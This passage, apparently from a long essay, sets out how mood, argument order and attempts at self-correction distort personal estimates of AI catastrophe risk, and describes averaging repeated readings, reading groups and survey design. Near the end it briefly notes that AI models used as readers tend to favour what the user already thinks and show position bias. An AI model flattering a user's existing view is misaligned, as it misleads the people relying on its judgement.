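White and Antonakis, in *Quantifying Accuracy Improvement in Sets of Pooled Judgments*, reanalysed the data and found no advantage in arguing against oneself over simply guessing again. Herzog and Hertwig had taken each student's median improvement across the 40 questions. Students who guessed again repeated their first answer 20% of the time, which counts as no improvement, and for 29 of these 51 students the median was zero. White and Antonakis instead compared each student's median error before and after averaging, and found that both groups improved by 5.1 years.

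In their reply, *The crowd within and the benefits of dialectical bootstrapping* (2013), Herzog and Hertwig defended their measure by arguing that people really are reluctant to change their answers. But they accepted that the advantage of arguing against oneself depends on how one measures accuracy. Both sides agree that averaging two estimates helps.

One of the instructions, to ask yourself whether your first guess was too high or too low, may do harm. *The Psychology of Second Guesses* (Gaertig and Simmons, 2021) found in nine studies with 8,465 people that this question made people more likely to give a second guess more extreme than their first, for example 20% after 30%. This helped when the right answer was extreme, but when it wasn't, the question reduced the benefit of averaging the two guesses and sometimes reversed it. Nobody knows whether the right P(doom) is extreme, so we suggest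 leaving this question out.

She could also imagine how someone she often disagrees with would answer. *Taking a Disagreeing Perspective Improves the Accuracy of People's Quantitative Estimates* reports that this helped in five experiments with 6,425 adults. Another team reanalysed the data and found no improvement. *Disagreeing Perspectives Enhance Inner-Crowd Wisdom for Difficult (but Not Easy) Questions* reports three further experiments, which suggest that the technique works only on hard questions.

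P(doom) is a hard question, but the technique also does much worse when the true answer is close to 0% or 100%, as Van de Calseyde and Efendić (2020) found in *Taking a disagreeing perspective improves the accuracy of inner crowds*. Suppose someone whose estimate is 1% imagines a worried friend's answer of 60%. Averaging the two in log-odds gives 11%, which is a large error if 1% was about right. Someone at 99% who imagines a calm friend runs the same risk in the other direction.

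### Risks that seemed smaller afterwards

The case for rereading in another mood is stronger if everyday changes in mood, not just those induced in laboratories, go with changes in how risky things seem. For *Emotion and reason in everyday risk perception* (2009), Hogarth, Portell and colleagues texted 94 students with part-time jobs at 30 random moments over ten working days. Each time, the students rated their mood from 1 to 10, noted what they were doing, and rated the risk it posed to their well-being.

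On a scale from 0 to 10, the average risk rating was 2.56. For each point that a student's mood was above their own average, their rating was 0.28 points lower. A mood four points higher would therefore go with a rating about 1.1 points lower. The study compared moments in the same student's life, so the link can't be explained by gloomy people leading riskier lives. But the study can't rule out that risky moments put students in a bad mood.

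Students who were happier on average also gave lower risk ratings, but with only 94 students this difference could have been chance.

After the two weeks, the students rated the risk of six of the occasions again, and their ratings were 0.48 points lower on average. The emotions they had reported at the time, especially how agitated they felt, helped explain the drop. The drop was smaller for more recent occasions, which suggests memory played a part.

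Hogarth and colleagues couldn't say whether the students' earlier ratings or their calmer, later ones were right. By the later ratings, the students may have forgotten details that had made a risk serious. They also knew how things had turned out, though the study found no sign that the outcome explained the drop. Our reader's Thursday estimate might have been lower because she was calmer or, if she had only thought back to the argument, because she had forgotten some of it. She should therefore reread the full text at every session instead of estimating from memory.

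### Setting up the readings

She needs one essay that argues for a high risk and one that argues against it. A plan for four readings could work as follows:

1. Before starting, she decides to read both essays four times, twice in a low mood and twice in a good one, and to average all four estimates whatever they turn out to be.
2. She leaves two or three weeks between sessions.
3. At the start of each session, she records her mood and its likely causes before opening either essay.
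4. She reads both essays in full. In each mood, she starts once with the case for risk and once with the case against.
5. She estimates P(doom) only after reading both, always in the same format, and puts the answer out of sight.
6. She looks at her earlier answers only after the last session.

Deciding in advance to average the four estimates is important because people average less often than they should. Otherwise the reader may pick the one that feels right, which brings her mood that day back into the result. Hiding the earlier answers helps keep the estimates independent. Van Dolder and van den Assem cite a finding that people with less working memory gain more from averaging their own guesses, presumably because they remember less of their first answer.

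To record her mood, she could use the Positive and Negative Affect Schedule (PANAS), a standard questionnaire that lists ten pleasant and ten unpleasant feelings. She rates each from 1 to 5, which gives two totals between 10 and 50. She should also keep the separate ratings, because "scared" and "hostile" both add to the unpleasant total but fear and anger may affect her estimate differently. The list doesn't include "sad", which she can add. If 20 words are too many, she could rate her overall mood from 1 to 10, as Hogarth's students did, and add ratings for fear, anger and sadness.

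A mood rating made before reading mostly measures incidental emotion. If the reader rates her mood again afterwards, the change gives her a rough idea of what the essays made her feel.

The plan has two weaknesses that she can't remove. She can't schedule her moods, so she may have to wait for a suitable day, and whatever cheers her up may also change what she thinks about AI. She also can't read the essays for the first time twice. When she reverses the order, she already knows both cases and may still hold the view she formed the first time. Four readings by her therefore balance the order less completely than one reading each by four people would.

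### Four readings worked through

Suppose she completes the plan and gets the following estimates, with log-odds in brackets. Each average is the mean of the log-odds, converted back into a percentage.

| Mood | Case for risk first | Case against risk first | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 30% (−0.847) | 20% (−1.386) | 25% (−1.117) |
| Good | 18% (−1.516) | 12% (−1.992) | 15% (−1.754) |
| Average | 23% (−1.182) | 16% (−1.689) | 19% (−1.436) |

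Her overall estimate is 19%. The gap between the two moods is about 0.64 in log-odds, so she put the odds of catastrophe 1.9 times as high in a low mood as in a good one. The gap between the two orders is about 0.51, or a factor of 1.7, which looks like a primacy effect.

A simple average of the percentages gives 20%, so the choice of scale hardly matters here. It matters much more when the estimates are far apart. The simple average of 1% and 50% is about 26%, while the log-odds average is 9%. Log-odds suit this purpose because the effects of arguments, and perhaps of moods, are more likely to add on that scale. But a single estimate very close to 0% or 100% can dominate the result, and an estimate of exactly 0% or 100% can't be averaged this way. If the two methods give very different results, she should report both.

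### Why the gaps could be noise

She has only one reading for each combination of mood and order, so she doesn't know how much her estimate would vary if both stayed the same. She therefore can't yet conclude that she has measured her own sensitivity to them.

If neither mood nor order had any effect, the four numbers would be four attempts at the same estimate. Their standard deviation in log-odds is 0.47. If someone's answers vary at random with a standard deviation of about 0.5, chance would produce a mood gap of at least 0.64 about one time in five, and an order gap of at least 0.51 nearly one time in three. She would need about 20 readings to have an 80% chance of detecting a real mood gap of 0.64.

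The order gap is similar in both moods (0.54 and 0.48), but this doesn't show that the effect is real, because a steady decline across the sessions could produce the same similarity. Suppose she gave her answers in the order 30%, 20%, 18%, 12%. If her log-odds had fallen by the same amount each time, she could have answered 29%, 22%, 17% and 12%, which is close to what she wrote. She may have been getting used to a frightening idea or thinking of more objections with each reading, and mood and order may have had no effect.

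If her life allows it, she can partly guard against this by holding the first and last sessions in a low mood and the middle two in a good mood, so that a steady decline affects both moods equally. The decline still affects the comparison between orders, and no arrangement of four sessions protects both comparisons.

So she should average the four readings and treat the gaps between them as hints. She shouldn't subtract 0.64 from every estimate she makes in a low mood, because she could easily overcorrect.

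She should also report a range, such as "about 19%, but anywhere from 12% to 30% depending on the day". This shows other people how stable her answer is, but it doesn't mean the right answer probably lies within that range, because the range doesn't reflect errors she repeated in all four sessions.

### When news changes both the evidence and the mood

When someone reads the same material twice, three weeks apart, AI news in between can change her mood and also give her a good reason to change her mind. Suppose a forecasting group moves its date for AI that can replace the best human AI researchers from 2029 to 2027, mainly because it estimates that AI is already speeding up research at one lab.

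Suppose our reader sees this news the day after she works out her average of 19%. She is frightened, and that evening her P(doom) is 35%. To separate the effect of the news on her estimate from the effect of her fear, she fills in the facts before the feelings.

| Part of the log | Entry |
|---|---|
| What happened | A forecasting group now expects AI that can replace top AI researchers in 2027. |
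| What is new to her | The new date, and the estimate of how much AI is speeding up one lab's research |
| Premise affected | The most capable systems' goals conflict with human welfare, because people have less time to prevent it. |
| Effect on the odds | Multiply by 1.2 |
| Feelings | Fear 4 out of 5, up from 2 yesterday; slept badly |
| Overall estimate tonight | 35% |

The written reason takes her from 19% to 22%. She has no written reason for the other 13 points, which may come from fear or from something she has noticed but can't yet put into words. She uses 22% for now. At her next session, she rereads the factual entries and decides again how much they should change the odds. The forecast will be the same in three weeks, but her fear will probably have faded. If she still thinks 1.2 is about right, she has a better reason to keep it.

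She chose the factor of 1.2 while frightened, so she should test it straight away too. If the group had pushed its date back by two years, would she have divided her odds by 1.2? If not, she is letting forecasts raise her estimate but never lower it. She should also count the news only once. A forecast is an opinion based on evidence, so if she had already accounted for the speed-up at the lab, the revision would add less. Ten articles about the same update add almost nothing, though each may frighten her again.

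A reader who isn't alarmed needs the same log. He may be tired of alarming forecasts and decide in irritation that this one changes nothing. That could be right, for example if he thinks the date has no bearing on whether people can give AI systems acceptable goals. But he should write that reason next to the forecast and put his irritation under feelings.

News also makes the readings harder to average, because those from before and after it are based on different evidence. Suppose the update had instead appeared after the two low-mood readings and before the other two. Our reader could multiply the odds from the first two by 1.2, which changes 30% to 34% and 20% to 23%. The average of all four then rises from 19% to 21%, and the mood gap grows from 0.64 to 0.82. Without this adjustment, the news would have hidden part of the difference between her readings in each mood. If the news is too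 large or confusing to express as a single factor, she should start again with new readings.

It also helps to decide in advance what would count as evidence. *Consider chilling out in 2028*, a post on the forum Less Wrong, suggests that if the situation in 2028 feels much as it did when the post appeared, people should pause and seriously reconsider their focus on doom. The post accepts that AI poses a real danger, but suggests that old, unrelated pain may make the danger always seem to be growing for some people.

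A fixed date is a good idea, but how a situation feels is a poor test, because mood can affect that too. The first reply also pointed out that many people who expect powerful AI fairly soon thought 2032–2037 the most likely period, so they didn't expect anything terrible by 2028. If nothing terrible happening by 2028 is 90% likely when the danger is real and certain when it isn't, then seeing that outcome should lower an estimate of 19% only to about 17%.

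A reader who accepts a forecast like the one in the log would be more surprised if 2028 passed without the predicted advances, and should then lower her estimate further. She could write down now that if no AI system can replace the best AI researchers by the end of 2028, she will reverse the increase she made because of the forecast.

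## How much to correct, and when a feeling is evidence

Four readings take weeks, and our reader may want an answer tonight. She knew on Sunday that she was gloomy and that gloom tends to raise estimates of danger, so she could take a few points off her 30%. But people who try this often take off too little or too much, and some correct for a bias they never had. She also has to decide whether a feeling needs correcting at all. Some writers think most people fear AI too little, while others think many of the people who fear it were already frightened before they had heard of it.

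### What a correction requires

In 1994, the psychologists Timothy Wilson and Nancy Brekke set out four conditions for correcting a biased judgement. A person has to notice the bias, want to fix it, know its direction and size, and be able to adjust her judgement by that amount.

On Sunday our reader met the first two conditions, but the third is much harder to meet. Under the assumptions used earlier, induced fear raises an estimate by about 0.45 in log-odds on average, but the effect varied widely between studies. If she is angry, she may not know whether the anger has raised or lowered her estimate, since anger about the risk and anger about something else can have opposite effects.

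The fourth condition can fail too, because her mood may already have changed what she thinks about the argument. *Flexible Correction Processes in Social Judgment* (Petty, Wegener and White, 1998) describes an earlier study in which students saw an advertisement during a programme that put them in a pleasant or neutral mood. The pleasant mood improved their opinion of the product whether or not they had a reason to think hard about it. Those who thought hard also had more favourable thoughts about the product, so they could have given sincere reasons for their opinion. A gloomy reader who takes five points off her estimate still has the reasons for pessimism that she thought of in that mood.

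Wilson and Brekke reviewed studies in which people were warned about a bias. In passages quoted in Econlib's *Overcoming Bias* (2010), they report that awareness sometimes removed the bias, sometimes led people to correct too little or too much, and sometimes made no difference. For example, people who have just been thinking about kindness usually rate a stranger as kinder than they otherwise would. When they realise that kindness is on their minds for an arbitrary reason, they often overcorrect and rate the stranger as less kind than if they had not been thinking about it.

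### Correcting for a bias that isn't there

Richard Petty and Duane Wegener explain such results by proposing that people correct for the bias they think they have. People overcorrect if their theory of the bias overstates its size, and make the bias worse if they have its direction wrong. In *The Flexible Correction Model*, Chien, Wegener and colleagues (2014) contrast this with an older view that people try to subtract whatever reaction they blame on the biasing factor. Subtraction can only correct for a factor that pulls a judgement towards itself, whereas people who use a theory of the bias can adjust in either direction.

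Petty and colleagues tested this with a speech in favour of compulsory final exams at Ohio State University. Students first read an interview in which the speaker either praised them or compared them unfavourably with students at the rival University of Michigan. Just before giving their opinion of the exams, some students read an instruction not to let their feelings about the speaker influence them.

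In the first experiment, with 120 students, the likable speaker was more persuasive only when students didn't get the instruction. The instruction didn't make them more sensitive to the difference between strong and weak arguments. Trying to be unbiased is apparently separate from reading carefully, so our reader can do either without the other.

The second experiment also varied how much its 56 students thought about the speech. Some learned that the exams might start the following year, so they had a reason to pay attention. Others learned that the exams were ten years away and had to remember a seven-digit number while reading. The table shows average support for the exams, on a scale from −16 to 16.

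| Students | Likable speaker | Dislikable speaker |
|---|---|---|
| Little thought, no instruction | 12.1 | 6.0 |
| Much thought, no instruction | 9.0 | 8.4 |
| Instructed to correct (both groups combined) | 9.3 | 11.6 |

Students who thought hard had almost no bias to remove, but the instruction changed their answers about as much as it changed everyone else's. As a result, they found the dislikable speaker the more persuasive of the two. Each group had only about seven students, so the exact figures are unreliable, but the pattern is still a concern. A careful reader who has already ignored an essay's alarming tone could correct for it anyway and end up less worried than the argument warrants.

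Partway through the experiment, Michigan beat Ohio State at football, ending Ohio State's hopes of a national championship. Petty and colleagues analysed the later sessions separately. Students in those sessions said they had made much less effort to ignore their feelings about the speaker (4.9 out of 11, compared with 7.5 before the defeat), and the instruction had no effect on them. Petty and colleagues suggest that people may not correct for a strong dislike, perhaps because it seems justified. Someone who is furious with AI companies, or with the people who warn about AI, may likewise think their anger needs no correction.

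People can overcorrect even when they know exactly which information to ignore. In a study described in *Overcorrection*, participants compared two job candidates who each had two positive letters of recommendation. One also had a negative letter that turned out to be irrelevant. Participants preferred that candidate, although the valid information about the two was the same. Similarly, a reader who learns that a frightening story in an essay was false may end up less worried than if she had never read it. If the false story was reassuring, she may end up too worried.

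Other texts can also prompt a correction. *Be yourself, image is nothing* reports two experiments in which advertisements made people think about the possible bias of product endorsers. The first used a tagline about that bias in one advertisement, and the second used a series of advertisements in which the same person endorsed different products. The corrections people made could reduce or reverse the usual effect of earlier advertisements on how they judged a later one. An article about how fear sells books could likewise make someone correct her reaction to the next warning about AI, whether or not that warning was written to frighten anyone.

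### Change the procedure, not the number

If a mood has raised an estimate, subtracting a guess at the effect in log-odds brings the estimate closer to its unbiased value only if the guess is less than twice the true effect. Suppose a reader's unbiased estimate is 15% and gloom has added only 0.1 in log-odds, so she writes down 16%. If she then subtracts the average of 0.45, she gets 11%, and her error grows from one percentage point to four. If she is wrong about the direction of the effect, any correction increases the error.

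A reader who expects some bias would be right to subtract her best guess at its average size if that guess were honest and well founded. But the experiments above suggest that people's theories of their own biases are often neither, and she has no record of correct answers about AI catastrophe from which to improve hers.

Changing the conditions under which she judges is safer, because she doesn't need to know how large the bias is. She can read again in another mood, swap the order of the essays, or score a version without loaded words. Stafford's everyday examples for individuals include avoiding hunger and fatigue, putting one's reasoning into words, and removing the information that sets off the bias.

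The last of these is often called blinding. *Exploring Preferences for 'Blinding' One's Own Judgment* (Fath, 2020) describes how leading American orchestras began holding auditions behind a screen in the 1960s. Women made up less than 10% of players at the foremost orchestras in the first half of the 20th century, and about a quarter at the top five by the mid-1990s. With the screen, judges didn't have to estimate how much their prejudice affected their judgements.

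Blinding may hide relevant information. Fath's example is a teacher marking an exam with multiple-choice questions and an essay. The multiple-choice score is a clue to how good the essay will be, but a teacher who sees a high score first may read ambiguous sentences more generously, and so count the score twice. It's better to mark each part separately and then combine the marks. Our reader could score an essay's argument after a friend has removed the author's name and P(doom), and only then consider how much the author knows about AI.

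She may not want to hide information that could bias her. In eight studies with 5,350 people, Fath found that people often chose to see such information even though they acknowledged that they should avoid it. Encouraging them to reflect first made them more likely to choose not to see it. She should therefore decide what to hide before she becomes curious about it.

### Should she be more afraid than she is?

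All of this assumes that the feeling is a source of error. In 2023, Carlsmith, the philosopher whose probabilities for six premises multiplied to 5%, argued that gut feeling can also be too weak, because people underreact to dangers they know only in the abstract. He quotes Katja Grace's remark that calling AI risk abstract is like calling the Second World War abstract in 1935. He himself had taken AI risk seriously for years without feeling that it was real.

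Carlsmith's main argument is about consistency. Suppose someone in 2023 thought there was an 80% chance that GPT-6, which didn't exist yet, would be frighteningly intelligent. They expected to put P(doom) at 50% if it was and 10% if it wasn't. Their P(doom) in 2023 should then have been 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10% = 42%. But going by gut feeling, they might have said 10%. Carlsmith thinks people who expect a future system to alarm them should feel that alarm now.

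He applied this to his own 5% estimate. He had put a 65% chance on the relevant AI systems existing by 2070, so his estimate implied only about an 8% risk of catastrophe if they did exist. He realised that he expected to be much more frightened than that when he was facing them.

Carlsmith himself raises the objection that someone with a phobia of flying can predict that a crash will seem much more likely once she is on the plane, yet she shouldn't raise her estimate today to match. He replies that it is a judgement call, but that his future self will know more than he does now. He also thinks people can grasp some things only by seeing them up close. For example, a soldier understands something about casualties that a journalist with an accurate count may not.

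The soldier knows better how bad a casualty is, but P(doom) measures how likely a catastrophe is, so the example is weaker than it looks. A defender of Carlsmith could answer that someone with only a vague idea of what "superintelligent" means will underestimate what such a system could do, which affects the probability. That is plausible, but it is a claim about AI, and the reader can assign it a probability like any other premise.

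We can tell from the consistency argument that today's estimate and the predicted one don't fit together, but not which of them is wrong. Our reader can deal with this by writing down conditional estimates now. Suppose she thinks there is a 75% chance that AI systems will soon do most AI research. She puts P(doom) at 24% if they do and 4% if they don't, which gives her 19% overall. If that happens and her estimate is then 40%, she should ask what else she has learned. If she has learned nothing else, either the 24% was too low or the 40% comes from panic, and she has to re-examine the premises to find out which.

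Carlsmith also describes a limit on how much anyone should expect to change their mind. A consistent reasoner can't think there is more than a 50% chance that her estimate will ever double, or more than a 10% chance that it will ever rise tenfold. Our reader, who is at 19%, should therefore think there is at most a 50% chance that she will ever reach 38%. The limit also applies to people who are nearly certain of catastrophe, so someone at 99.99% should think there is at most a 1% chance of ever dropping to 99%.

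Becoming a little more worried over time can be reasonable. In an example that Carlsmith credits to Grace, someone on a river thinks there is an 80% chance of a waterfall ahead, and a 10% chance that any waterfall would be big enough to kill her, so her risk of death is 8%. If there is no waterfall, a sign along the river will say so. She will probably pass that spot without seeing a sign, and her estimate should then rise to 10%, because she then knows there is a waterfall. A jump to 50% would need another explanation.

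### Dread that was there first

In *Consider chilling out in 2028* (2025), Valentine Smith suggests that some people's dread of AI comes from something else. His parents had heard that the air would be unbreathable by the 1970s and that a population collapse would end civilisation before the twenty-first century, so later warnings sounded familiar to them. His father thought that people who can't face their own deaths see the end of the world in whatever problem is at hand. Smith suspects that the source may be pain from infancy, before they had words for it. He thinks that when people with such pain meet, they confirm one another's horror. This feels a little like comfort but never relieves the pain, so the talk gets darker.

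Smith's argument is hard to dismiss, because misplaced dread is easy to miss when the danger is real. Anyone who questions the dread seems to be denying the danger. Smith describes telling a stranger at a retreat in about 2015 that humanity was ignoring its real problems. The man said he didn't understand all of it, but that Smith seemed upset, and offered him a hug. Smith began to cry. He still thought his ideas were sensible, but he had also been upset without noticing.

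A failed prophecy is weaker evidence than it seems, though. Some dangers pass because people act on the warning, as programmers did before the year 2000. And nobody could look back on a correct prediction of extinction, so every such prediction that people remember is false. We would also expect alarm to keep growing if a real danger were getting closer, so we can't tell from the growth alone whether Smith's explanation or the ordinary one is right. Smith concedes that his explanation would be hard to disprove, and that someone confident about the AI problem could sensibly ignore the explanation.

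A reader can still test whether her dread comes from something other than AI. If she felt the same dread about something else before she had heard of AI risk, or if it lifts when her own life improves although nothing has changed in AI, some of the feeling probably isn't a response to AI. Carlsmith and Smith could both be right about her, if she feels too little about machines she has never seen and too much because of an old grief.

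In 2011 the economist Tyler Cowen described a broader error, which he called the fallacy of mood affiliation. He argued that people first choose a mood, such as optimism or pessimism, and then collect opinions that suit it. One of his examples was people who play down well-supported accounts of particular environmental problems because they are pleased that air and water have become cleaner.

His best evidence is that opinions on questions that ought to be independent are often all gloomy or all cheerful. But such opinions can also follow from a shared reason. Someone who expects AI to become very capable may sensibly expect both large job losses and a higher risk of catastrophe, whatever their mood. Opinions that fit the same mood but conflict with each other are stronger evidence of its influence. For example, a gloomy person might believe both that AI is worthless hype and that it will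 soon overpower humanity, while a cheerful person might believe that AI will soon cure most diseases but could never be capable enough to be dangerous.

### The cost of feeling it

Even if Carlsmith is right that most people feel too little, trying to feel more can do harm. *A note of caution on believing things on a gut level* is a student's account of coming to feel both the risk from AI and the certainty of his own death at about the same time. He became depressed, lost much of his motivation to work, and put off his exams. He also examined his beliefs about AI more closely and thinks his views improved somewhat, but not enough to justify the harm. He mentions a history of obsessive rumination and other difficulties in his life, and doesn't assume that others would react as badly.

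Carlsmith's essay had included a caution about mental health, and he replied that how to handle gut feelings well in practice is a different question from what they show about the truth. The student's experience suggests these questions are hard to separate. He says he began to think less clearly, and that feeling his beliefs had, overall, made him worse at forming true ones.

His advice is for people who can already act on a belief without feeling it, and who have reason to think they are vulnerable. Such a reader can put P(doom) at 19% and make decisions based on that estimate without trying to feel it. He doesn't recommend changing the estimate to feel better.

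### "You only believe that because you're anxious"

A belief in AI catastrophe isn't false just because anxiety produced it, though people who go further than Smith or Cowen sometimes argue that it is. An anxious person who finds a lump may be convinced that it is cancer because she is anxious, and it may still be cancer.

Suppose a man puts P(doom) at 10% and a friend tells him that she expects catastrophe. He thinks she would be three times as likely to say so if it were true as if it were false, so he moves to 25%. He then learns that she is anxious about everything and would have said the same either way. Her opinion is therefore no evidence either way, and he should go back to 10%. To go below that, he would need a reason to think she is more likely to expect catastrophe when none is coming. The participants who compared job candidates overcorrected in roughly this way when they treated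 a discredited letter as a point in the candidate's favour.

Her anxiety also isn't evidence for or against any argument she gave. If she said that companies profit from building AI agents, he can check that without knowing how she feels. He has more reason to be cautious when he has to take her word for something, such as a premise she scored at 0.9 without saying why. He might also ask how she came across her arguments. If mostly worried people spend years looking for reasons to worry, the available case for danger may be more complete than the case against it, even if every argument for danger is sound.

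The same reasoning applies to optimism. Someone may believe that AI is safe because he works for an AI company, or because he has young children and can't bear the alternative. That doesn't make AI dangerous, but it means his confidence alone shouldn't reassure anyone. It's easy to invent a psychological explanation for either belief. If such explanations refuted beliefs, they would refute both the claim that AI will cause a catastrophe and the claim that it won't, one of which must be true.

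### Three causes, three responses

What our reader should do with a feeling depends on what caused it:

1. If the cause has nothing to do with AI, the feeling is not evidence. She should keep her written reasons, treat tonight's number as provisional, and read again in another mood.
2. If the wording of the text caused it, she should score a plain version of the argument and use that score.
3. If the content caused it, she should find the claim she is reacting to and count that claim, once, as evidence.

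In the first case, it should help to ask "What do I know about this?" instead of "How do I feel about it?". *The persistent use of negative affect by anxious individuals to estimate risk* (1998) found that pointing out an irrelevant cause of people's mood reduced its effect on their judgement when they assumed they should judge by facts, not feelings. This worked however anxious they generally were. The results also suggest that people rely more readily on a feeling that fits their usual temperament, so habitual worriers may be slow to suspect their worry, and habitually cheerful people their good mood.

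In the second case, the reader may overcorrect to punish the author. Suppose a lurid essay raises her estimate of the chance of catastrophe from 10% to 25%, but the plain version of its argument has a likelihood ratio of 1.5 to 1 in favour of catastrophe. She should end at 14%. If she drops to 7% because she is annoyed at having been manipulated, she has treated bad style as evidence that AI is safe.

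In the third case, she has to separate how bad the outcome would be from how likely it is. Fear at the thought of everyone dying is a reasonable response to how bad it would be, but it isn't evidence of how likely it is. If she is angry that a company ignored its own safety tests, she should count that fact as evidence and not raise her estimate further because she is angry.

If the reader can't find a claim behind her feeling, the feeling can still be evidence, provided it is more likely to occur when the danger is real. An experienced engineer's unease about a familiar machine may meet that condition, because the engineer has been right and wrong many times and has learned from it. Nobody has had that kind of practice with AI catastrophes, so the reader should treat an unexplained feeling as a reason to look again but not to change her estimate.

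Most feelings have more than one cause. Suppose a reader gets a promotion in the morning, reads a very funny article dismissing AI risk in the evening, and finds that her estimate has fallen from 19% to 8%. The promotion has nothing to do with AI, and the jokes disappear when she rewrites the argument in plain words. That leaves the article's report that outside testers managed to shut down every one of a company's agents. She had not known this, and she thinks it should multiply the odds of catastrophe by 0.8, which lowers her original estimate to 16%. She uses that figure until she has reread the article on a more ordinary day.

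## How to run a fair reading group, survey or AI-assisted review

One person needs weeks to read two essays in both orders and in different moods. A group can balance the order in one evening by having half its members start with one essay and half with the other, which is called counterbalancing across people. A dozen people are enough to do this, but measuring how much the order matters takes hundreds. AI models can serve as extra readers, but the order of the texts can affect their answers too, and those answers tend to favour what the user already thinks.

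### A reading group of twelve

Suppose our reader and eleven friends want to discuss one essay arguing that AI is likely to cause a catastrophe and one arguing that it isn't. She could run the meeting like this:

1. She shuffles the names and assigns six people to read the case for risk first and six to read the case against first.
2. Everyone writes down a baseline estimate and their mood.
3. Everyone reads both essays in one sitting, with no rating in between.
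4. Everyone privately writes down a final P(doom) and a score for each main premise, and hands these in before anyone discusses the essays.
5. She averages each half's estimates in log-odds, then averages the two results.
6. She shows the group both averages and the full range, and the discussion begins.

Chance has to decide who reads what first. If people choose for themselves, the worried ones may all start with the case for risk.

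Suppose six people read the case for AI risk first and give an average estimate of 24%, while another six read the case against it first and average 14%. Averaging the two figures in log-odds gives 18%. If reading an essay first moves everyone towards it by the same amount in log-odds, the two shifts cancel. Differences in mood should partly cancel too, but varying the reading order can't correct for a mood the whole group shares. For example, if the group meets the evening after alarming AI news, fear may affect all twelve estimates.

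The private scores matter because people influence one another once they start talking. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had people judge claims about unfamiliar science and technology after reading a debate between two AI systems. They compared several ways of combining judgements, including discussion and independent voting. A weighted vote did best, raising the share of correct answers from 46% to 65%. In discussion panels of similar judges, people in the minority who were right gave up their answer more often than people in the minority who were wrong switched to the correct one.

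Reading both sides also seems worth the time. Individual judges in the same research improved from 41% to 58% correct after a debate, but did not improve when a single AI expert argued for one answer. The improvement could be measured because the questions had known answers. A group estimating P(doom) can use the same method but can't check whether it worked.

### How many people it takes to measure an order effect

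The gap between 24% and 14% is only weak evidence of a primacy effect. If individual estimates have the spread assumed earlier (a standard deviation of 1.5 in log-odds), chance alone would produce a gap at least this large between two groups of six nearly half the time.

The number of people needed in each order is roughly:

people per order = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d² ≈ 15.7 ÷ d²

d is the true gap between the two orders in standard deviations. The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% threshold for significance, and the 0.84 from requiring an 80% chance of detecting the gap. The table adds a small allowance for very small groups. Its second column shows what each gap would mean if people reading in one order averaged 10%.

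| Gap (d) | Average in the other order | People per order |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 13% | about 390 |
| 0.3 | 15% | about 175 |
| 0.5 | 19% | about 64 |
| 1.0 | 33% | about 17 |
| 1.8 | 62% | about 6 |

A group of twelve could therefore reliably detect an order effect only if it moved people from 10% to about 62%. For a more plausible gap of 0.3, the group would get a significant result less than one time in ten. It can balance the order of arguments but can't measure the effect of order, so finding no significant gap doesn't show that its members are unaffected. Using baseline estimates might halve the sample sizes in the table, but they would still be far too large for one reading group.

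About 65 groups of twelve could pool their results to detect a gap of 0.2, provided that each group splits its members between the orders and collects scores before discussion. If each group read in a single order and talked first, members' scores would resemble one another, and many more groups would be needed. The required number of people is multiplied by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the group size and ρ is the correlation between members' scores. With twelve members and a correlation of 0.2, this factor is 3.2, so each order would need about 1,250 people instead of 390.

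### Designing a survey

A survey can reach these numbers. The software should randomly assign each person an order and an answer format to use throughout, and give some people a control text instead of the essays. Varying the format as well as the order requires few extra people. If 800 people are split evenly across two orders and two formats, each combination has only 200 people, but the comparison between orders still uses all 800.

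The control text should match the essays in length and style but give no reason to change P(doom). Suppose estimates rise by five points after the case for risk and by two after the control text. Being asked twice, or guessing what the researchers want, could account for two of the five points, which leaves three for the essay. AI Impacts' text about music showed that a control is just as important when people rate how compelling an argument is.

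The answer format affected estimates in the same polls, and answer buttons can also hide changes in a person's estimate. One button covered 5–25%, so someone who moved from 6% to 24% would have chosen the same button both times.

### Before and after, or only after?

In an after-only survey, people read a text and then estimate P(doom), and the researchers compare groups who read different texts. In a before-and-after survey, people also give an estimate before reading. This baseline makes the comparison more precise, but it may change how people respond to the text.

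Clifford, Sheagley and Piston (2021), in *Increasing Precision without Altering Treatment Effects*, argued for asking participants the same question before and after the treatment. In six experiments, they found that this made the estimates much more precise, with no significant change in the treatment effects. Many political scientists then adopted the design.

Later results conflict on whether asking for people's views both before and after an argument distorts its measured effect. McDonald and Hanmer (2023), in *Evaluating methods for examining the relative persuasiveness of policy arguments*, compared this design with asking only afterwards, using arguments about statehood for Washington, DC, and government negotiation of drug prices. The warning that negotiation could limit access to new drugs lowered support by 23 points when people were asked only afterwards, and by 51 points when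 they gave a baseline and answered again after each of two arguments. People may have taken the repeated question as an invitation to change their minds.

Jordan, Ollerenshaw and Trexler (2025), in *Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications*, ran six experiments with 13,163 people and found instead that asking twice made effects slightly smaller. They still recommend asking twice in most cases, even when the two questions are close together. By the estimate they cite, an after-only survey needs about 1,000 people to detect an effect of 0.2 standard deviations, somewhat more than the formula above gives, while a survey with a baseline needs 200 to 600.

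Someone comparing two orders of arguments should usually ask for people's estimates both before and after they read. If asking twice exaggerates or shrinks everyone's response by the same proportion, it will change the gap between the orders by that proportion too, but it won't create a gap where there was none. Someone who wants to claim that an essay raises P(doom) by five points has more reason to ask only afterwards, because any exaggeration from asking twice would inflate that figure.

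A third design collects an estimate after each essay and averages the results across both orders. Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Analyzing Within-Subject Experiments*, show that this gives the right answer only if the first essay's average influence on the second estimate is the same in both orders. Two opposed essays will almost certainly fail to meet this condition.

Suppose that after one essay, people who read the case for risk give estimates 0.6 higher in log-odds than people who read the case against. If order has no effect, the gap between the groups' average estimates will be zero once everyone has read both essays. Averaging the two gaps gives 0.3, half the true difference between the essays. The researchers should use the first estimates to compare the essays and the final ones to compare the orders. They shouldn't rely on a statistical test to decide whether averaging is safe, because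 the usual test failed to detect an artificial carryover effect that Liu and Zhang added to real data.

This design also requires an interim rating, which may itself create an order effect, as in the homeopathy experiments.

### AI models as second readers

An AI model can read both essays in seconds, without the low mood that a human reader might bring from a bad week. But when a model compares two texts, it may favour the first or the last one it reads, which researchers call position bias.

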